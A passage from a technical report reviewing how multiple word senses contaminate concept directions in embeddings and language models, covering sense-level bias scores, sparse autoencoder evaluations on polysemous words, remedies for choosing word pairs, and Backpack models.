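| word2vec, one per word | 49.4 | 42.5 |
| sense2vec, one per part of speech | 52.4 | 42.6 |
| MSSG, up to three clusters per word | 23.0 | 6.6 |

Tagging helped with grammar but hardly at all with meaning, and clustering made the results much worse. In one grammatical example, given the pair "aparente" and "aparentemente" (apparent, apparently), word2vec matched "completo" (complete) with "incompleto" (incomplete), while the tagged vectors gave the right answer, "completamente" (completely). We would expect this if the difference between the tagged vectors represents the change from adjective to adverb more clearly.

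Accuracy alone cannot show that separate sense vectors give a cleaner direction, since an analogy can succeed even when the differences between word vectors are inconsistent. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* proposes baselines that leave out the difference, but neither analogy study used them. The gap between 15% overall for MSSG in Portuguese and more than 90% in English is another reason for caution. The languages and texts differ, but some of the gap may come from Shi and colleagues' generous scoring.

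Iacobacci and colleagues measured how similar the relation between one pair of words is to the relation between another pair. For each pair, they chose the two senses, one from each word, that were closest to each other, and subtracted one sense's vector from the other's. They then compared the two differences using a measure that depends on length as well as angle. They report strong results on standard tests of word and relational similarity.

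Of the methods here, this one comes nearest to computing a concept direction from senses. But the score only compares pairs with each other and doesn't measure what else their differences contain. Choosing the closest senses is also risky. For "king" and "queen", these might be the monarchs, but they might equally be the playing cards or the chess pieces, which occur in almost identical contexts. A researcher who wants the male-to-female direction would have to choose the senses by hand, which BabelNet's labels make possible.

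### Bias scores by sense

Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, scored each sense of a word separately. "Black" can be a colour or a race, "Japanese" a language or a nationality, and "nurse" a person or an activity. A single vector for the word gives both senses the same score. Zhou and colleagues used two sets of static vectors for WordNet senses, LMMS and ARES, and measured how strongly each sense was associated with pleasant or unpleasant words or, for occupations, with gender. To score a word as a whole, they averaged its sense vectors with equal weights.

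| Sense | LMMS, word | LMMS, sense | ARES, word | ARES, sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, race | 5.36 | 4.64 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| Black, colour | 5.36 | 1.64 | 5.40 | 4.83 |
| Nationality | 7.78 | 7.01 | 6.94 | 5.75 |
| Language | 7.78 | 8.23 | 6.94 | 7.38 |
| Occupation, noun | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Occupation, verb | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In LMMS, the racial sense of "black" scores almost three times as high as the colour sense. The word-level score of 5.36 doesn't show this difference and isn't between the two sense scores. One reason may be that the average of several vectors is shorter than the vectors, which raises its cosine with anything they all resemble. In ARES the two senses differ much less, so the size of the difference depends on which set of vectors is used. The racial comparison also uses only this one word.

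The results for occupations are easier to interpret. With both sets of vectors, the noun is more gendered than the verb, and the word-level score is between the two. If nearly all of a word's occurrences have one sense, as they probably do for "engineer", a real word vector would be closer to that sense than this average is.

On an older test, which measures, for example, whether flowers are associated with pleasantness more than insects are, the sense vectors showed more bias than the word vectors in all five categories. This is weaker evidence, because the score uses the most similar combination of senses for each pair of words, and having more vectors raises that maximum even if they don't correspond to real senses. A random split would show how large this effect is. On a test of gender associations, the sense vectors showed less bias than the word vectors.

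Zhou and colleagues also scored sentences with BERT, on a scale from −50 to 50 where 0 is neutral and positive scores mean a preference for stereotypes. The smaller version scored 10.2 for the racial sense of "black" and −6.6 for the colour. The larger one scored −17.6 and −8.9. Both versions score the two senses differently, but their racial biases run in opposite directions.

In a final experiment, they computed a gender direction by averaging differences such as "he" minus "she", and measured its cosine with the sense vectors of six occupations. The noun senses all leaned male except that of "nurse", which leaned strongly female, and the verb senses were less gendered. If the score were a plain dot product instead of a cosine, a word's score would be exactly the average of its senses' scores, so a word with one sense at +0.4 and another at −0.4 would look neutral.

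Separating the senses here improved the measurement of the occupations but didn't change the direction, which was still computed from word-level vectors for the gendered words. Splitting "he" and "she" might have changed little, since neither is very ambiguous as a pronoun. However, WordNet has no entries for pronouns, so it is unclear what their vectors contain. Pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "guy" and "gal" would be a better test. A researcher could compute the direction once from whole words and once from the senses that refer to people, then compare the scores of words about cards, chess and bees on the two directions.

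## Sparse features, better pairs and other remedies in language models

Retraining a large language model on text sorted by sense would be expensive. The practical options are to split the vectors a model already has, choose word pairs with less contamination, or design the model differently. Few of these remedies remove both the words' other senses and the shared content that leaks in.

### Sparse autoencoders on ambiguous words

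A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vector x as a sum of learned feature directions d:

x ≈ x₀ + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_M(x) d_M

There are many more features than dimensions, and no activation f is negative. Training minimises the squared error of the sum plus a penalty on the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. This resembles Arora and colleagues' sparse coding, but uses contextual vectors from a language model. If the monarch and playing-card senses each had a feature, a researcher could delete the playing-card feature and keep the other.

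*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that how well an autoencoder has separated mixed meanings is usually judged subjectively. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used labelled data instead. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing collection, each pair sharing a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same sense in both sentences, as with "space" in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, it has different senses, as when one of the two sentences is about astronauts walking in outer space.

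For each pair, they compared the features with the highest activation at the word in each sentence. An ideal autoencoder would give the same feature for the same sense and different features for different senses. The table shows the results for three publicly available autoencoders. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
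| Same sense, same feature (recall) | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Different senses, different features (specificity) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

In GPT-2 small, 62% of the pairs with different senses had the same strongest feature. In the other two models, the strongest feature was almost unrelated to the sense. In Gemma, it was the same for 74% of the pairs with the same sense and 70% of the pairs with different senses. The three autoencoders come from different layers and have different designs, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

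The test may underestimate the separation, because a sense could have its own feature that is only the second or third strongest. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature can reflect something other than meaning. They multiplied some of these features by the unembedding vectors to see which tokens each feature makes more likely. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, the top tokens were "flight", "plane" and "shuttle", and for "space" meaning the gap between teeth, they were "Layout", "occupied" and "spaces". But for "ball" meaning a dance, the top token was "oons", which completes the word "balloons".

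### Better reconstruction does not mean better separation

Designers of autoencoders usually try to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Two designs that do this are TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero. The older ReLU design sets only negative values to zero. Minegishi and colleagues trained all three on GPT-2 small and scored them by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of same-feature pairs that have the same sense). ReLU scored highest, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. They conclude that an autoencoder with a better trade-off between error and sparsity does not necessarily separate senses better.

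The conclusion holds, but F1 is a poor measure of how well a design separates senses. An autoencoder that gave every pair the same feature would have an F1 of 0.67, about the same as JumpReLU. The two halves of the test are equally large, so specificity can be calculated from recall and precision. The last column was calculated this way for layer 4 for this report, as was the precision of ReLU.

| Design | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
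|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| JumpReLU, starting threshold 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.67 | about 0.01 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

JumpReLU separated almost none of the different senses, while TopK separated more than ReLU but also split more pairs that had the same sense. TopK may therefore be more useful for removing a foreign sense from a direction than its last place suggests. All of these autoencoders are unusually dense, so the results may not carry over to sparser ones. The ReLU version had 531 active features at a time, whereas a few dozen is typical.

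With ReLU in layer 4, increasing the number of features from 8 to 64 times the number of dimensions raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67, but adding more features lowered it slightly. In layer 6, accuracy was still rising at 128 times the number of dimensions.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that specificity increased from about layer 6 of 12 onward, and that in layer 4 it was higher for the output of the attention heads than for other parts of the layer. They infer that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish senses. This is plausible, since context reaches a word through attention, but specificity is weak evidence for it. As they point out, an autoencoder with random features would have a specificity near 1. Reconstruction also gets worse in deeper layers, and noisier features would raise specificity. At the default size, accuracy was slightly lower in layer 6 (0.64) than in layer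 4 (0.66), and the attention output had a lower F1 than the other parts.

### Training features to separate senses

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changed the training of a sparse autoencoder to discourage features that mix unrelated things. The method trains a second, much smaller autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. If the second one can easily rebuild a feature from a few shared parts, the feature is probably a blend, and the training penalises it. A 2024 study had used such a second autoencoder to split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

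Levinson trained autoencoders on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with and without the penalty. Without it, one feature covered both "too hot" and "me too". With it, one feature covered "too" meaning excess, mostly in contexts of regret or bad outcomes, and another covered "too" meaning "also". "Let" had one feature without the penalty and three with it, for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission. In Gemma-2-9B, the method separated the food and web senses of "cookies".

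This before-and-after test of sense separation in a language model concerns features rather than a concept direction. The examples come from a search for features that had split, so they don't show how often a mixed feature separates. Over the whole set, the average tendency of two features to be active on the same token fell by 7.5%. To measure how clear the features are, Levinson gave a language model a description of each one and asked it to tell real examples from altered ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and 51.6% of matched features improved.

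For "too", this score was 0.73 for the mixed feature, and 0.68 and 0.17 for the two that replaced it. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature has only one sense. The penalty also made the model's loss rise slightly more when the autoencoder's output replaced the real vector, by 3.1% compared with 2.5% without the penalty. A stronger penalty made features occur together more often, not less.

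### Subtracting an unwanted sense

Suppose a researcher has a contaminated direction g and a feature with direction d for an unwanted sense. The obvious correction is to subtract the part of g that lies along d:

g − (g·d) d

The following calculation, derived here, uses the earlier example of "count" and "countess" with equal shares of the two senses. This gives g = u + 0.5m − 0.5b, where u, m and b are mutually perpendicular unit vectors for the concept, the noble title and the counting sense.

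| What the researcher removes | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 |
| A feature for b | 0.89 |
| Features for b and m | 1.00 |
| One of four features that share b equally | 0.83 |
| A feature that mixes m and b equally | 0.82 |
| A feature that mixes u and b equally | 0.64 |

Removing the foreign sense helps, but the leaked content m remains until the researcher removes it too. If the autoencoder has split the counting sense over several features, removing one of them has little effect. Subtracting a feature that mixes both senses of "count" changes nothing, because its overlap with m cancels its overlap with −b. Subtracting a feature that mixes femaleness with counting makes the direction worse, because it removes part of the concept and adds more of the foreign sense.

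The researcher could instead delete the feature from each contextual vector before computing differences. But sparse training sets small activations to zero, so a faint trace of the card sense in a sentence about monarchs might not activate the card feature. Deleting the feature would then leave the trace in place. Subtracting along d from the averaged direction doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the feature's direction.

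Autoencoders also usually describe the contextual vectors of one layer, whereas Park and colleagues' directions come from unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim about linear representations has to name the model, the location in it, the feature and the data. By that standard, a card feature in a middle layer is no evidence about γ(king). The unembedding vectors would need a separate dictionary, and LLaMA-2 has only 32,000 of them to learn it from.

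### Choosing better pairs

A researcher can also avoid contamination by choosing the words more carefully. The rules and calculations here are this report's own.

**Using only words with one sense** removes both kinds of contamination, because neither word in a pair then has a foreign sense, but it may leave few pairs. If 7% of words are homonyms and words enter pairs independently, about 86% of pairs contain no homonym, so a list of 11 pairs would shrink to nine or ten. If the researcher also excludes polysemous words, which make up 84% of English words by the higher estimate, only about 3% of pairs remain, or less than one pair from the list of 11. By the lower estimate of 40%, about four of the 11 would remain.

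The surviving words would also be rarer than usual, as Gladkova and colleagues found with their animal list. Rare words have vectors based on fewer occurrences, and tokenizers often split them, so they may not have their own unembedding vectors. If one column has rarer words than the other, the direction will include a difference in frequency.

Dropping pairs also makes the average noisier. Suppose that each of n differences contains, besides the concept, an unrelated part as long as the concept itself, which would produce the average cosine of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues measured. Suppose also that j of the pairs contain the same foreign sense at strength κ. Dropping those pairs brings the average closer to the concept only if

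n < κ² j (n − j)

With 11 pairs and κ = 0.5, the value for equal frequency weights, dropping the contaminated pairs never improves the cosine, however many there are. If three pairs are contaminated, the full list gives a cosine of 0.949 and the eight clean pairs give 0.943. If both senses are at full strength in the vector, κ is 1, and dropping the three pairs raises the cosine from 0.926 to 0.943. Replacing ambiguous words with clear ones is better than dropping them, if replacements exist. These cosines also weight all errors equally. A researcher who plans to use the direction on texts about card games may prefer to drop the pairs anyway, accepting more noise to avoid a systematic error about cards.

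Another remedy is to **use pairs whose extra senses match**, such as "mole" and "moles". This rule keeps many more pairs than the first when the concept is an inflection. It seldom works for concepts such as male to female, because related words rarely have parallel sets of senses. Each sense must also make up the same share of both words' uses, and checking this requires text labelled by sense. The rule also favours regular words, so a singular-to-plural direction would come mostly from pairs that differ by an "s" and would contain that spelling difference too.

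**Placing the word in a sentence that fixes its sense** works only for contextual vectors, and only if the words that settle the sense come before the position where the researcher takes the vector. It is best to use the same sentence for both members of a pair, such as "The crown passed to the king" and "The crown passed to the queen", because with different sentences the subtraction would also pick up the difference between their topics.

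This rule loses few pairs but limits the result to the chosen contexts. Leaving out sentences in which only one of the two words sounds natural can also remove real differences in how people write about kings and queens. That is an advantage if the researcher wants the concept itself rather than the way people usually express it.

### Fitting a direction to prompt differences

Nguyen and Leng derive their sum of scaled prompt differences from a statistical model. They treat each scaled difference as a sample x from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is a bell-shaped distribution for directions:

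p(x) ∝ exp(t μ·x)

Here μ is the true concept direction and t measures how closely the samples cluster around it. The most likely μ points along the sum of the samples, whatever t is. For differences δ₁, …, δₙ, the estimate is therefore

μ̂ ∝ δ₁/‖δ₁‖ + … + δₙ/‖δₙ‖

In a second version, they measure length after a transformation based on the covariance of the unembedding vectors. In effect, this divides each difference by the spread of the changes it would cause in the scores of all tokens. In their experiments on truthfulness and utility, both versions gave nearly the same direction as the plain mean of the differences.

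The scaling can reduce contamination that affects only a few pairs. A difference with a large foreign part is long, and scaling it to length one reduces its influence. Suppose ten differences equal the concept exactly and an eleventh also contains a foreign part three times as long as the concept. The plain mean has a cosine of 0.96 with the concept, and the scaled sum has 0.996 (calculated here). If every difference contains the same foreign part, the scaling does not help. Under the model's assumption that differences scatter evenly around the concept, anything they all share counts as part of μ.

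Nguyen and Leng used the direction to pick truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, with three LLaMA-2 chat models. The direction was one to two percentage points more accurate than one from principal component analysis. This supports the method, but truthfulness does not involve an ambiguous pair of words.

Their male-to-female test does, since it uses Park and colleagues' word lists. But each prompt is a single word followed by a space, so no context shows which sense of "king" is meant. Adding the resulting direction to LLaMA-2's final vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king", as intended. The direction from principal component analysis lowered them, but that method determines only a line, so the sign has to be chosen by other means. As in Park and colleagues' experiment, these odds provide little evidence about foreign senses. The tests therefore don't show how much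 a longer prompt that fixes the sense would help.

### Words as sequences of tokens

Most words consist of several tokens, so Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, represent a word by the ordered list of its tokens' unembedding vectors, which they call a frame. A concept is an average of the frames of the words in a synset, a WordNet entry that groups synonyms for one meaning, such as "car", "automobile" and "auto". A multilingual version of WordNet adds words like the Spanish "coche". To get a direction such as male to female, they subtract one concept's frame from the other's and take the valid frame closest to the result.

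Representing a word as a frame, with one unembedding vector per token, removes one obstacle to choosing better pairs, because the word no longer has to be a single token. For most models, less than 1% of the entries in the multilingual WordNet are single-token words. A frame also keeps the order of the tokens, so "ad" and "mit" give "admit" in one order and the Spanish "mitad" (half) in the other. But a single-token word such as the French "est" has a frame with only its usual unembedding vector, so the frame changes nothing for it.

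Averaging the vectors of several synonyms should reduce the contribution of unintended senses. If each synonym is a single token whose vector is half the intended sense and half an unrelated one, and all these senses are orthogonal, the cosine between the average and the intended sense is 0.71 for one word, 0.87 for three and 0.95 for ten (calculated here). Words from other languages are especially useful, since Spanish "coche" need not share the other meanings of "car". Patterns of polysemy that recur across languages, such as using one word for a school and its building, would not average out.

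Valois and colleagues did not test any of this. A word can belong to several synsets, and it has the same frame in each, so two synsets that contained only that word would give the same concept. The paper's main check was that words project positively onto their own concepts, while random frames project close to zero. The positive projections are partly a consequence of the method, because each concept is computed from an average that includes those words. Valois and colleagues also used the difference between the concepts for woman and man to steer Llama 3.1, by choosing among its most likely next tokens. The text moved towards the concept for woman, but this gives no information about other senses of the words involved.

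### A model with several vectors per word

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built separate vectors into the model itself. A Backpack gives each word 16 fixed vectors, which they call sense vectors. To predict the next token, it adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

o = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_jℓ C(x_j)_ℓ

C(x_j)_ℓ is the ℓ-th sense vector of the j-th word, and a Transformer, the standard design for language models, computes the nonnegative weights α from the whole text. The model then multiplies o with the output vectors to get the scores. Context can therefore change the weight of a sense vector but not the vector itself. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the same formula to Chinese characters.

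The design loses little accuracy at a small scale. A Backpack with 170 million parameters had a perplexity of 20.1, against 20.2 for a Transformer with 124 million. In smaller Backpacks with less training, using 16 sense vectors per word instead of one lowered the perplexity from 38.6 to 26.0. Hewitt and colleagues did not test larger models.

They found that the tenth sense vector of words such as "nurse" and "CEO" contains a gender stereotype that affects the model's choice of pronouns. They reduced or removed this vector and measured the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after prompts such as "My CEO said that". A ratio of 1 means no bias. For comparison, they removed the difference between "he" and "she" from the profession word's vector in an ordinary Transformer.

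| Model and change | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Transformer, unchanged | 7.02 |
| Transformer, "he" minus "she" removed | 6.72 |
| Backpack, unchanged | 4.34 |
| Backpack, tenth sense vector removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack, best share removed for each profession | 2.16 |

Removing one vector reduced the excess of the Backpack's bias ratio over 1 by 44%, while the subtraction in the Transformer reduced the Transformer's excess by 5%. "He" and "she" are hardly ambiguous, so other meanings of these words probably don't explain the Transformer's poor result. More likely, its later layers reintroduce the bias from other parts of the word's vector. Even a direction free of other meanings may therefore have little effect if it is subtracted at the wrong place in a model.

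In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the direction for "Apple" with the one for "HP" in every sense vector of "MacBook". The model then continued a text about the MacBook with sentences about HP's computers. Hewitt and colleagues show only a few samples, but these illustrate how changing a word's sense vectors once can alter the model's predictions in different contexts.

This is close to what a researcher would want to do with the card sense of "king". But Hewitt and colleagues say that their sense vectors do not correspond to word senses as usually understood. For "science", one vector favours "fiction", another "replication" and another "settled", which are different continuations rather than different meanings. The vectors also apply to a word only when it appears in the context. When the model predicts "king" as the next word, it still uses a single output vector for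 all the word's meanings, so γ(queen) − γ(king) is as ambiguous as in any other model.

One could instead subtract a sense vector of "king" from the sense vector of "queen" with the same number. Vectors with the same number tend to have similar roles across words. The twelfth, for example, contains related words for almost every word. This would avoid choosing among all possible combinations, which made some of the older tests unreliable. But if the twelfth vector of "king" contains everything related to kings, it may well contain the playing-card meaning too.
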